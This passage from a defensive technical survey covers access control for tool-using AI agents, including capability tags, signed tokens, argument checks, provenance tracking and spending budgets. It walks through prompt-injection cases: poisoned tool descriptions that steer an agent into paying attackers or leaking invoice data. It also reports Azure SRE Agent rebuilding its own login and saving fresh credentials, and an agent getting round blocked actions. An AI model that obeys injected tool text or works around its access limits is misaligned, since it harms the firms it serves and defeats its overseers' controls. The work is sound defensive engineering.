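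A poisoned tool description could still lead to an excessive grant. A tool's provider often writes its documentation, so the description of `supplier_lookup` could claim that the firm must make a small verification payment before reading any invoice. A policy writer that relied on this claim might add `spending` to the grant for a summary. APEX assumes that its registry of tools is trustworthy, which is more realistic if the host uses descriptions and tags that its own staff have reviewed and pinned. The request may also contain an attacker's text, for example if the bookkeeper pastes in a supplier's email. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more access than the user intended.

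Restricting the input can leave out information the policy writer needs. *Pincer* (2026) gives the example "Summarize my tax documents", which does not include their location. Pincer therefore lets in additional context. This is less of a problem for capability tags, because the request clearly needs permission to read and no permission to send or pay. The location matters when the host limits the grant to particular files.

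Checking the policy writer's output also helps, but different checks catch different mistakes. A fixed upper limit stops the model from granting anything the administrator has ruled out, though it doesn't check whether a grant fits the request. In Zhu and Wang's experiment, all 40 unsafe drafts were within the fixed policy. ConLeash uses a model to translate prohibitions into rules, then has a separate model call write test cases and runs each new rule against them. This catches some errors, but both calls could misunderstand the user in the same way.

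The circularity objection is therefore convincing when the policy writer reads outside content or unreviewed tool descriptions. If it reads only a clean request and a reviewed list of tools, the main remaining danger is a mistake that no attacker caused. Such mistakes seem common enough that a person should confirm any grant that includes `spending` or `external-messages`. In Zhu and Wang's test, the model that best identified the exact records also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution.

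### Grants for two invoice tasks

With only four tags, the firm can apply PRISM's removal test by hand. Suppose its accounts contain every invoice and every supplier's bank details:

| Tag removed | "Summarize this month's invoices" | "Pay this week's invoices" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `private-data` | Fails, because the assistant cannot read the invoices | Fails, because the assistant cannot find what the firm owes |
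| `network` | Succeeds | Succeeds, using the bank details in the accounts |
| `external-messages` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| `spending` | Succeeds | Fails, because the assistant cannot pay |

The smallest grants are:

grant(summarize) = {`private-data`}

grant(pay) = {`private-data`, `spending`}

Neither grant includes `network`, so the assistant cannot call `supplier_lookup` in either task. If the host also hides tools outside the grant, the poisoned description never reaches the model. The assistant might well have called `supplier_lookup` if it had been available, so a record of past calls would be a poor guide to which tags to grant.

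The firm can narrow the payment task further by splitting it in two, as Zhu and Wang recommend for requests with several stages. The first grant contains only `private-data` and lets the assistant list the invoices due this week. After the bookkeeper approves the list, the host issues a second grant that adds `spending` for those invoices.

If the firm's accounts did not include bank details, the payment would fail without `network`. The smallest grant would then contain three tags, and the attacker could supply a false account number. The firm could keep the two-tag grant by having the bookkeeper enter the number from a source the firm already trusts.

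## The check on each tool call

A grant has no effect until something compares each proposed call with it. Microsoft noted in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in point where a policy decides whether a call may run. Writing the rules into the model's prompt is a weak substitute. When Microsoft tried it, more than a quarter of the adversarial scenarios still succeeded.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds the missing step. It treats every tool call the model proposes as an untrusted request. A policy engine decides whether to permit the call and, if so, issues a capability token for it. A separate gateway then checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

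### From a proposed call to a token

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoices. AGENTCAP has no capability tags. Its policy contains a rule for each tool, so a host that uses tags could load the rule for `pay_invoice` only when the task's grant includes `spending`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give an example rule for a banking tool called `send_money`. Adapted to the invoice assistant, it would look like this:

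| Part of the rule | Value for `pay_invoice` |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Transfers from the firm's bank account |
| Permitted intents | `pay_bill`, `send_payment` |
| Minimum trust score | 0.8 |
| Prerequisite | A valid token for `read_invoices` |
| Lifetime of the token | 30 seconds |
| Budget | 1 call |
| Protected argument | The recipient |

The model reads an invoice and proposes a call to `pay_invoice`. Along with the recipient and the amount, it states an intent, `pay_bill`. A wrapper around the tools sends the proposal to the policy engine, which checks seven conditions in order:

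1. The agent is not sandboxed, which in AGENTCAP means that it has not lost all its permissions after repeated suspicious behavior.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. The protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The stated intent is on the tool's list.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, from the same session, for every prerequisite.
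7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

The engine issues a token only if all seven conditions hold. If one fails, the engine records the reason and returns it to the agent, which can look for a permitted alternative. The denial also lowers the agent's trust score.

A legitimate payment passes every condition. If hidden text in an invoice causes the assistant to request a payment during a summary task, the request fails the second condition because the host has not loaded the rule for `pay_invoice`. A payment to a false account number from `supplier_lookup` should fail the third condition, but only if the policy's author has marked that tool's results as untrusted.

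### The token and the gateway

The token identifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the stated intent. It has its own identifier, an issue time, an expiry time and a call budget. It also records the agent's trust score at the time of issue, the prerequisites, the groups of permissions that must not be combined, and a reference to the audit record of the decision. The policy engine signs all of this, so the gateway can detect a forged or altered token without contacting the engine.

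A signature can't show what has happened since the token was issued. The gateway therefore makes its own checks just before the call runs:

- The token has not expired.
- Nobody has revoked it.
- It has calls left in its budget.
- The agent presenting it is the agent it names.
- The requested action and resource match those in the token.

If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call to the payment tool and returns the result. The token can't be used again, because its budget was one call. A second payment would have to start again from the seven conditions.

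The token does not contain the recipient or the amount, so the gateway cannot use it to check that they match what the policy engine examined. AGENTCAP relies on its wrapper to send the same arguments to the policy engine and the gateway, and its threat model assumes that an attacker cannot control or bypass the wrapper.

Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, and verifying one took 79.9. Saving time is therefore not a good reason to reuse an earlier approval, a shortcut that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

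### Why the stated intent is not trusted

The model chooses which intent to state, and an attacker's text may already have misled the model. An assistant about to pay a fraudster can state `pay_bill` as easily as one paying a real supplier, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the stated intent as evidence that a call is harmless. They use it to tie the call to a purpose the policy already permits for that tool, and they record it in the audit log so an investigator can compare it with what happened.

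This makes the intent check one of the weaker conditions. It could stop a confused model from using a tool for an unapproved purpose, but it would rarely stop an attacker who wants the tool to do its normal job for the wrong person.

### Delegation to a second agent

Suppose the firm adds a payments agent, and the assistant hands it the approved invoices. Sending it a message gives it no authority to pay. The assistant has to delegate a token, and AGENTCAP accepts the new token only if:

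action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth

The primes mark the payments agent's token. Depth is the number of further times an agent may pass the authority on. For example:

| | Assistant's token | Payments agent's token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Write | Write |
| Resource | Transfers from the firm's bank account | Transfers from the firm's bank account |
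| Budget | 5 calls | 2 calls |
| Time left | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

The payments agent can make two transfers within 20 seconds and cannot delegate to anyone else. It could not exchange its token for one that reads the firm's email, even if the assistant instructed it to. The policy must also permit delegation between these two types of agent, and both agents must be in the same session.

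When the payments agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the one the policy engine issued. It checks the signature, limits and revocation status at each link without relying on earlier results, so revoking the assistant's token also disables the payments agent's. In controlled tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

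The budget inequality applies to each delegated token separately. If the assistant gave five calls to each of three agents, every token would satisfy the inequality, but together they would permit 15 payments. A firm that wants a total limit of five also has to count the other agents' calls against the assistant's own budget.

The principle comes from older capability systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states the rule that a holder can pass on weaker authority but never stronger. In OAuth, by contrast, only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions, and exchanging one token for another leaves no record of the original chain, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities.

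### Trust scores and revocation

AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8 by default. A normal outcome raises the score slightly, and an anomaly cuts it by 30%:

after a normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

after an anomaly: t′ = t(1 − 0.3) = 0.7t

An anomaly is either a denied request or a completed call that the host labels suspicious. Three in a row have these effects:

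| Anomalies | Calculation | Score | Effect on the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 0.800 | It can request payment tokens |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.800 | 0.560 | It falls below the payment rule's minimum of 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.560 | 0.392 | It loses its existing permissions to write |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.392 | 0.274 | It falls below 0.3, loses all permissions and is sandboxed |

After a single anomaly, the assistant would need 79 normal outcomes to raise its score from 0.560 back to 0.8 and pay invoices again. A sandboxed agent fails the first issuing condition, and each new denial lowers its score further, so a person would presumably have to restore it.

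Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, rates and thresholds. The agent lost all its permissions after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the settings. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which always went through, so this was a limited test of the harm to legitimate work. The score belongs to the agent, not to the tool that misled it, so `supplier_lookup` could try to provoke three denials and stop the firm from paying anyone. An attacker whose calls all satisfy the policy would not lower the score unless the host had some other way to recognize those calls.

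Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source system that checks tool calls, has a similar score from 0 to 1,000. Such scores are probably most useful for stopping an agent that keeps testing the policy for gaps, but they cannot recover a payment that has already gone through.

### In the application, at a gateway or in the operating system

The enforcement point can be inside the agent's application, at a gateway in front of its MCP servers, or in the operating system.

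A check inside the application has the most information. It can use the bookkeeper's request, the tool's name, the arguments and the source of each value, and it can cover built-in tools as well as MCP servers. But the agent may be able to interfere with it. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that one line of code can disable a safety library that runs in the agent's own process.

Microsoft had a related problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials for later use. Microsoft concluded that better checks in the same process would not have solved the problem, and moved the agent's code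 and tools into a separate virtual machine.

A gateway is a separate program, so the agent cannot easily edit it. It works without changes to the agent or the servers. *Mandato* (2026), a design for such a gateway, requires the servers to accept connections only from the gateway, because the agent could otherwise bypass it. The firm can arrange this for its own accounts server. A public server like the one behind `supplier_lookup` may accept connections from anyone, so the firm would also have to block the agent's direct access to the internet.

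A gateway can inspect a request but not what the server does with it. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* gives the example of a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its Azure MCP server in March 2026. An attacker could supply a web address where the server expected the name of an Azure resource. The server would then contact that address and reveal its access token. Checking who sent the request would not have prevented this, because the server itself made the dangerous connection.

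The operating system can control which files a program opens and which addresses it contacts, no matter which tool started the program. But it has little information about what those actions mean. For example, an encrypted connection to the bank looks much the same whether it carries a balance check or a payment to a stranger.

| Location | What it can check | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
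| Inside the application | Every tool call, its arguments and the user's request | What a tool's own code does, and interference by an agent that can reach the check |
| MCP gateway | MCP calls and their arguments | Shell commands, built-in tools and what a server does after receiving a call |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network addresses on that computer | The purpose of a permitted connection, and anything on a remote server |

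Because these gaps differ, a firm that handles payments should check tool calls at more than one location. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) warns that this can introduce errors. The software at each location has to translate an action into a request to the policy engine, and it may lose an argument, rewrite a website's name or change a number. The same policy could then permit a call at one location and refuse it at another.

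### Skills that run shell commands

Suppose the bookkeeper installs a skill whose script formats invoices but also sends them to an attacker. The agent runs the script in the host's built-in shell, so an MCP gateway doesn't check it.

The model is unlikely to notice either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that when an agent runs a script, only the output enters its context, not the source code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skills run on the user's own computer, and the user has to turn on file and network isolation. Without that isolation, a skill has the same access as the user.

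Restricting which skills an agent may load does not solve this. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* warns that its list of permitted skills is "not a host shell authorization boundary". The page advises operators to restrict the shell separately, using a sandbox, a separate user account, a list of permitted commands and narrow credentials. Microsoft found a similar gap in Azure SRE Agent, where the agent could perform a blocked action through a channel that bypassed the checks.

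AgentBound, the system whose manifests list 18 kinds of access, has a sandbox that works at the level of the operating system. Bühler and colleagues designed it to start an MCP server as follows:

1. It creates a container, an isolated environment that begins with no privileges.
2. It makes only the approved folders visible inside the container, as read-only where appropriate, and passes in only the approved environment variables.
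3. It installs the server's software.
4. It looks up the network addresses of the approved websites, permits connections to those and blocks all others.

Installing packages before closing the network leaves a small risk. A malicious package could run code during installation, while the network is still open, but it would have access only to what was already in the container.

AgentBound puts MCP servers in containers but does not confine the agent's built-in shell. To cover the invoice-formatting skill, the host would have to turn off that shell and provide another through a sandboxed MCP server. The script could then read the approved invoice folder but could not connect to the attacker. *Sandlock* (2026) takes a more direct approach on Linux by confining each command the agent starts, without requiring changes to the agent's main loop.

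Bühler and colleagues tested the sandbox with a server that tried to steal a private login key. Without the sandbox, the theft succeeded. With only the network blocked, the server read the key but couldn't send it. With the full restrictions, it couldn't read the key at all.

They also ran four servers from a public collection of attacks. The sandbox stopped the two that tried to contact an unapproved address and missed the other two. One of those exploited a database that the server legitimately needed. The other was a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The clock tool attack resembles the diverted invoice payment, in which no program opens a forbidden file or contacts a forbidden address. The protection adds only a few tenths of a second when a server starts and less than a millisecond per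 operation after that.

A container shares its host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so Microsoft chose small virtual machines for Azure SRE Agent to give each agent its own kernel. Microsoft also keeps real credentials outside the virtual machine. A program inside receives a meaningless handle, which a proxy replaces with a real credential as the request leaves. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so it does much the same job as a capability token. A tool can still return a password as ordinary data, for example from a configuration file, and Microsoft is piloting a filter for that case.

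### What MCP authorization decides

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification in force since July, mainly governs whether a client may use a server and what broad permissions it has there. It applies only to servers reached over HTTP. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from the environment instead.

The specification is based on OAuth. For a remote accounts server, the process runs roughly like this:

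1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should state which scopes, or named permissions, the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client sends the user to an authorization server, where the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues an access token for that particular MCP server.
4. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server must validate it.

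Binding each token to one server gives some protection against a poisoned tool. If the attacker behind `supplier_lookup` receives a token for that server and tries it on the firm's accounts server, the accounts server must reject it. Apart from this, the specification does more to protect servers from unauthorized clients than users from malicious servers, because the server checks the token.

Scopes resemble capability tags, and a server may require different scopes for different arguments. But scopes can accumulate, because a client whose token lacks a required scope should ask for a new token with the old scopes as well as the missing one. An assistant that reads invoices and then pays one could still have permission to pay when it writes its next summary. To restore least privilege, the host would have to discard the token between tasks.

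Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the specification does not standardize checks on the intent of each call, the source of its arguments, its prerequisites or forbidden combinations of permissions. They cite the November 2025 version, but the July 2026 version does not add these checks either. It also removes sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). AGENTCAP ties its tokens to sessions, so a host would now have to create and track its own session identifiers.

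Authorization is also optional, and many servers don't use it. InfoQ cites a March 2026 scan of more than 500 servers, which found that 38% had no authentication on critical endpoints. Dhamsania (2026) points out in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the protocol launched without an authorization framework, so servers from its first year may rely on outdated assumptions.

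### Microsoft's guidance for deployers

Microsoft's 2026 guidance fills in much of what the protocol leaves to the host. In October, Microsoft advised developers to write a "capability contract" before connecting a tool. Its example happens to be an agent that reviews invoices:

| Part of the contract | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | Read one approved invoice |
| Identity | An identity used only by this agent |
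| Resource | One storage container |
| Forbidden operations | List all, upload, overwrite, delete |
| Limits | 20 reads per run, 5 MB per file |

Every requirement should lead to a role assignment, a restriction in the tool's argument list or a check when the tool runs. Microsoft treats any requirement that cannot become one of these as not yet enforceable. It also recommends narrow tools such as `get_invoice` over general ones such as `execute_command`. Narrow tools help reduce the risk from shell access, since an agent without a shell cannot run a skill's script through it.

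Microsoft asks organizations to do several other things:

- Give each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose.
- Base roles on small tasks, and separate reading from writing.
- Grant extra permissions only for the duration of a task, and remove them automatically afterwards.
- Have every service check the agent's permissions on every call, even if an earlier component has already done so.
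- Record who authorized each action, which role the agent used and what changed.
- Practice disabling an agent and revoking its credentials before an emergency.

It suggests starting within 30 to 90 days by listing agent identities and removing broad roles, before deploying more agents. Checking permissions in every service will be the hardest part for a small firm. The firm can configure its own accounts server, but its bank may see only a valid login and have no way to check which agent or task a payment came from.

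Identity and roles also don't determine whether a particular action should happen now. Microsoft describes a separate service for that decision, which agents consult before each tool call. It can allow the call, refuse it, require approval or mask data. The Azure SRE Agent team is still developing a system to judge which changes are safe to make unattended. For now, its agent can read without approval, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked.

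## Limits on amounts, recipients and other arguments

A grant that includes `spending` permits `pay_invoice` no matter who receives the money. A false account number from `supplier_lookup` also satisfies the tool's schema if it has the right number of digits. To stop the payment, the host must check the value of the argument.

### What three frameworks leave out

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a check in software that developers commonly use to build agents. The June 2026 audit covered specific versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It examined what happens after a model proposes a call and before the call takes effect.

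| Framework | What it checks by default | What happens to the argument values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | The tool runs with them |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | The tool runs with them |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of permitted actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other values as the model wrote them |

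All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses calls that violate it. Developers can add such a check themselves, for example by requiring a person's approval. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a design choice that leaves this work to developers, not as a security bug. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have its own checks.

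Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the gap by giving LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a mock payment system, and a similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex. No model wrote those calls, but in a companion test of 27 models, 12 cheaper models attempted a similar unauthorized call in an average of 60.3% of trials, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

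### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call before the tool runs, without using a language model. For the invoice assistant, with a ceiling of $5,000 per payment, its stages would work like this:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses any other tool, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value from a list of permitted ones. The attacker's account is not on the firm's list of supplier accounts, so the payment fails here.
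3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number from 0 to 5,000.
4. **Idempotency.** The host must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment service still has to spot the repeat.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate permits the call only if it has passed every stage, and refuses it if the check itself crashes.

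The payee list helps only if an attacker who can change the proposed account cannot also change the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that the policy stay fixed during a conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output, even when someone prepares it in advance. At the invoice firm, a person would have to add each new supplier to the list.

Testing exposed a bug in an early prototype. Programs use a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results, and asking whether NaN is greater than 5,000 gives the answer "false". A rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling therefore lets NaN through. The corrected rule states what it allows:

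allow only if the amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included invisible characters, wrong data types and missing idempotency keys. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 spent 40 rounds trying to get a forbidden call through, and ScopeGate returned the reason for each refusal. All 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts failed. Another nine attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate also allowed all 10 ordinary calls.

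ScopeGate's designer ran these small tests with mock payments. They cover 48 tricks that the designer thought of and whatever one model came up with in 40 rounds. Ten ordinary calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about a one in nine chance of allowing all ten.

### Where a value came from

A payee list suits a firm that pays the same suppliers every month, but it is less useful when the assistant has to pay someone new. The host can instead use provenance, the record of which source a value came from.

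AGENTCAP, whose policy engine issues a token for each permitted call, checks the provenance of the arguments its policy marks as protected. Whoever writes the policy labels the user's request and selected fields in the firm's own applications as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. AGENTCAP records the values that each source supplies during the task. If a proposed recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, the policy engine refuses the call. If the bookkeeper also typed the number into the request, the call passes.

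The labels can apply to single fields. An invoice record might have a bank details field that only the firm's staff can edit, and a notes field copied from the supplier's document. Trusting the whole record would mean accepting an account number from the notes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some attacks still worked on an older model, GPT-4o, because the policy had either not marked the argument as protected or not labelled the field that carried the attacker's value.

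Agents also combine values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system called PACT, which gives a combined value the lowest trust level of its sources:

trust(combined value) = min(trust of source 1, trust of source 2)

If the assistant builds a payment reference from the firm's invoice number and a code from `supplier_lookup`, the reference is only as trustworthy as the code. PACT has a separate rule for each argument, so a host could accept that reference but refuse an account number from `supplier_lookup`.

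### ToolFence's typed permissions

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine provenance with limits on the tool and the number of uses. Leaving out some minor fields, a ToolFence permission has four parts:

permission = (tool, effect, argument bindings, budget)

The effect is a label such as READ, COMMUNICATION or FINANCIAL, much like a capability tag. The budget is the number of times the agent may use the permission. A binding sets out where the value of one argument may come from:

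| Binding | Permitted values | Example for the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | An exact value from the user's request, or from a trusted record fixed before the task starts | An account number the bookkeeper typed |
| Derived | A value from a named field in the output of a named tool, during the current session | The amount due on an invoice from `read_invoices` |
| Free | Anything | The wording of a note to the supplier |

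If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission is:

(`send_money`, FINANCIAL, {recipient = BillPay, amount = $100}, 1 use)

A separate model writes the permissions before the agent starts. It receives the user's request and host-reviewed tool schemas but not third-party descriptions, so a poisoned description cannot influence it. The host then fills in each tool's effect from its own records, which prevents the model from labeling a payment as a harmless read.

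A monitor that uses no language model checks each call against these permissions. Its design is a guarded colored Petri net, a mathematical model in which tokens carrying data move between "places" when a condition holds. One place holds the current stage of the task, another holds the permissions, and a third holds the tools' outputs. A call can go ahead only if:

the stage is right ∧ the tool and effect match ∧ every argument satisfies its binding ∧ uses left > 0

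Suppose a tool returns text telling the agent to pay Mallory instead of BillPay. The name "Mallory" is stored with the tool outputs, and nothing stored there can become a permission. If the model proposes `send_money(Mallory, 100)`, the tool, effect and amount match the permission but the recipient does not, so the monitor refuses the call. It allows `send_money(BillPay, 100)` and reserves the permission's single use in the same step, so an identical second payment fails. In one experiment, removing the bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

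Permissions written in advance may omit a step that the task turns out to need. ToolFence can then send the proposed call to a reviewing model, which may approve a new permission. The agent must propose the call again, and the monitor checks it as usual. Fewer tasks fail this way, but the decision again depends partly on a model. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious step look necessary, and the reviewer may then approve too much.

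A derived binding is only as good as the source it names, which could be `supplier_lookup`.

Sensitive bindings have a similar weakness. In one test task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and ToolFence allowed the payments because the number came from the user. ToolFence wrongly allowed five of the experiment's 285 unauthorized calls, all in that task. A bookkeeper who copies a fraudster's account number into the request would cause the same failure. Checking provenance cannot catch this, but checking against a list of accounts that someone has verified with the suppliers could.

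### Trusted values the user did not choose

The wrong value can also come from a trustworthy source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, and a provenance check accepts it because the directory is trusted. The invoice assistant could make the same mistake with two suppliers with similar names.

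The IntentFlow paper tested 50 cases like this. A check based only on provenance let all 50 through. The paper's own system compares each recipient, file path or web address with what the user's request authorizes, using a hand-written directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into an address. It blocked all 50 cases and completed all 50 ordinary tasks. A stricter check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50 cases but refused 16 of the ordinary tasks, because people often refer to a person or service indirectly.

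IntentFlow can also be too strict. In a separate test on web addresses, it completed only 14 of 30 ordinary requests. A version that asked the user about unclear cases completed 28, on the generous assumption that the user always answered correctly.

In the main benchmark, none of the 134 attacks on recipients, files and similar arguments succeeded, but 24 of the 32 attacks on text and other content did. An attacker could thus put false information in an email even when a check ensures that it goes to the right supplier. Ameur and colleagues also gave IntentFlow correct records of what each user had authorized and which arguments needed strict checks. When software had to identify those arguments in unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them.

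### Budgets across copies and retries

A ceiling of $5,000 per payment does not limit the total, since an attacker could attempt ten payments of $4,900. The firm also needs a total budget. Keeping a running total is easy when a single agent makes one payment at a time, but the total can be wrong if several copies of the agent are running or the connection is unreliable.

If $1,000 remains and two copies of the assistant check the balance at the same moment, each can pay $800, and together they overspend by $600. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this kind of error with agents running in parallel. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with a simple shared counter, and in none with a counter that made each agent wait its turn. The paper studies the cost of running models, where overspending is a familiar problem. In a catalog of 110 reports from public software projects (63 of them confirmed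 incidents), the most common cause was an agent that kept retrying.

Retries are more dangerous with payments. If the connection to the bank fails halfway through, the assistant may not know whether the money has left. If the host returns the $800 to the budget and tries again, the firm may pay twice.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a protocol for both problems. It is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force for discussion in September 2026.

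The draft starts from a limitation of signed tokens. A token can state a budget of $2,500, but every copy of the token states the same $2,500, and none of them records what the other copies have spent. The balance therefore has to be in a shared database:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each payment goes through three steps:

1. **Reserve.** The host submits the exact action, the amount and an operation ID. The database refuses if the ID is already in use or the amount is more than what remains. Otherwise it adds the amount to "reserved".
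2. **Admit.** Just before the host contacts the bank, the database checks that the permission is still valid and moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed".
3. **Reconcile.** The host records the outcome. If it cannot tell whether the payment went through, the amount stays in "consumed". The database restores money only if it can prove that the payment never got past the first step.

Here is how two copies of the assistant might share the $2,500:

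| Event | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Copy A reserves $900 | $900 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Copy B asks for $1,800 and the database refuses | $900 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Copy A contacts the bank | $0 | $900 | $1,600 |
| The connection fails and the outcome is unknown | $0 | $900 | $1,600 |

The firm may lose $900 of its budget to a payment that never happened. Schrock accepts this because the alternative risks spending the same allowance twice. ToolFence and *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system that checks agents' calls, similarly record a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown.

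The same database can control delegation from one agent to another. AGENTCAP checks each agent's budget separately, but in Schrock's protocol the database subtracts each allowance from the first agent's balance before the second agent can use it, so the first agent cannot give away the same allowance twice.

All of this depends on one authoritative database, because two separate databases that accept the same token can each permit the full $2,500. A firm that cannot arrange a shared database should either let only one program spend from the budget or describe the limit as applying to each program separately. Schrock's software also does not yet recheck at the protocol's second step whether someone has revoked the permission, and nobody else has implemented the protocol.

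A working budget puts a firm upper limit on losses. A payment system called *APEX*, unrelated to the contract-based system of the same name, expresses the guarantee for a series of accepted payments c₁, c₂, … and a budget B:

c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ B

If the system checks the budget B before it sends the money, an attacker can still take any amount up to B in each budget period, but no more.

### Wallet limits for pay-per-call tools

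Some tools charge a fee for each call, and x402 is the most widely used way to pay these fees. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, nearly all in a digital currency tied to the dollar. When the agent calls a tool, the provider replies with a price. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its money, then signs a payment, and the agent repeats the call with the signed payment attached.

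*Who told the agent it could spend?* (Canton, 2026) describes how a wallet could check the amount, the recipient and its spending policy before signing a payment for the use of a tool called `pay_invoice`. These checks apply to the provider's fee for using the tool, which is separate from the amount due on the invoice. The wallet could hold the fee to five cents while the tool sends $900 to the wrong account, so the firm needs limits on both payments.

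A malicious provider can raise its price or send the agent through a loop of small charges. The software in *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) limits spending per call, per day and per website, and rejects duplicate payments by checking each one against a list of earlier ones. Several processes can share that list, but if the shared copy stops responding, the software falls back on a list in memory, and two processes could then each accept the same payment. Base's developer guide, *Call a paid service*, recommends using durable storage to enforce a cap on total spending across all processes, and keeping the wallet's policy independent of anything the paid service returns.

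Commercial wallets differ in how they prevent the agent from changing its spending limits. Coinbase lets the user set a maximum per call and per session, for example $0.05 and $5.00, and the agent cannot change either. At those settings, a provider could collect at most 100 payments of $0.05 in a session. The agent can send money only to x402 services, but this is a weak limit on recipients because an attacker can run one.

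According to *Custom policies*, Circle's wallets have limits per transaction, day, week and month, and the user confirms any change with a code sent by email. This confirmation protects the limits only if the agent cannot read the user's email. Circle's global limit does not restrict which blockchain programs the agent may call, so the company advises adding a list of approved programs.

Some payments have no fixed amount. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the wallet authorizes a maximum, and the provider deducts what it charges. To be safe, the wallet should count the whole maximum against the budget immediately, as Circle does when an agent authorizes another program to take money from its wallet. Ling and colleagues point out that even when the amount is fixed, an x402 signature covers the payee and the amount but not the item the agent is buying. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, records the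 user's constraints, such as a budget and permitted payment methods, in an "open" mandate, and uses a separate "closed" mandate to authorize a specific amount for a finalized purchase.

The simplest limit on an agent's spending is the balance of the account it draws on. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* warns that its payment agent has no built-in spending cap and that a company must set caps in separate policy rules. Even without those caps, the agent can't spend more than the company has put in its vault. The invoice firm could likewise have `pay_invoice` draw on a separate bank account that has no overdraft and holds only enough for this week's invoices.

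## Dangerous combinations of permitted tags

A limit on one call's arguments may not stop a leak that takes two calls. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice assistant to check this month's suppliers against an outside company register. The task needs `private-data` to read the invoices and `network` to look up the suppliers, so the host grants both tags:

tags(`read_invoices`) = {`private-data`} ⊆ grant(check)

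tags(`supplier_lookup`) = {`network`} ⊆ grant(check)

The assistant calls `read_invoices`, which adds the invoices to its context. It then calls `supplier_lookup`, whose poisoned description, like the one in Microsoft's scenario, contains instructions to send recent invoice totals along with the supplier's name. The assistant does so, and the attacker receives the firm's records. Each call passed its check because the grant covers both tools and the firm had approved the provider.

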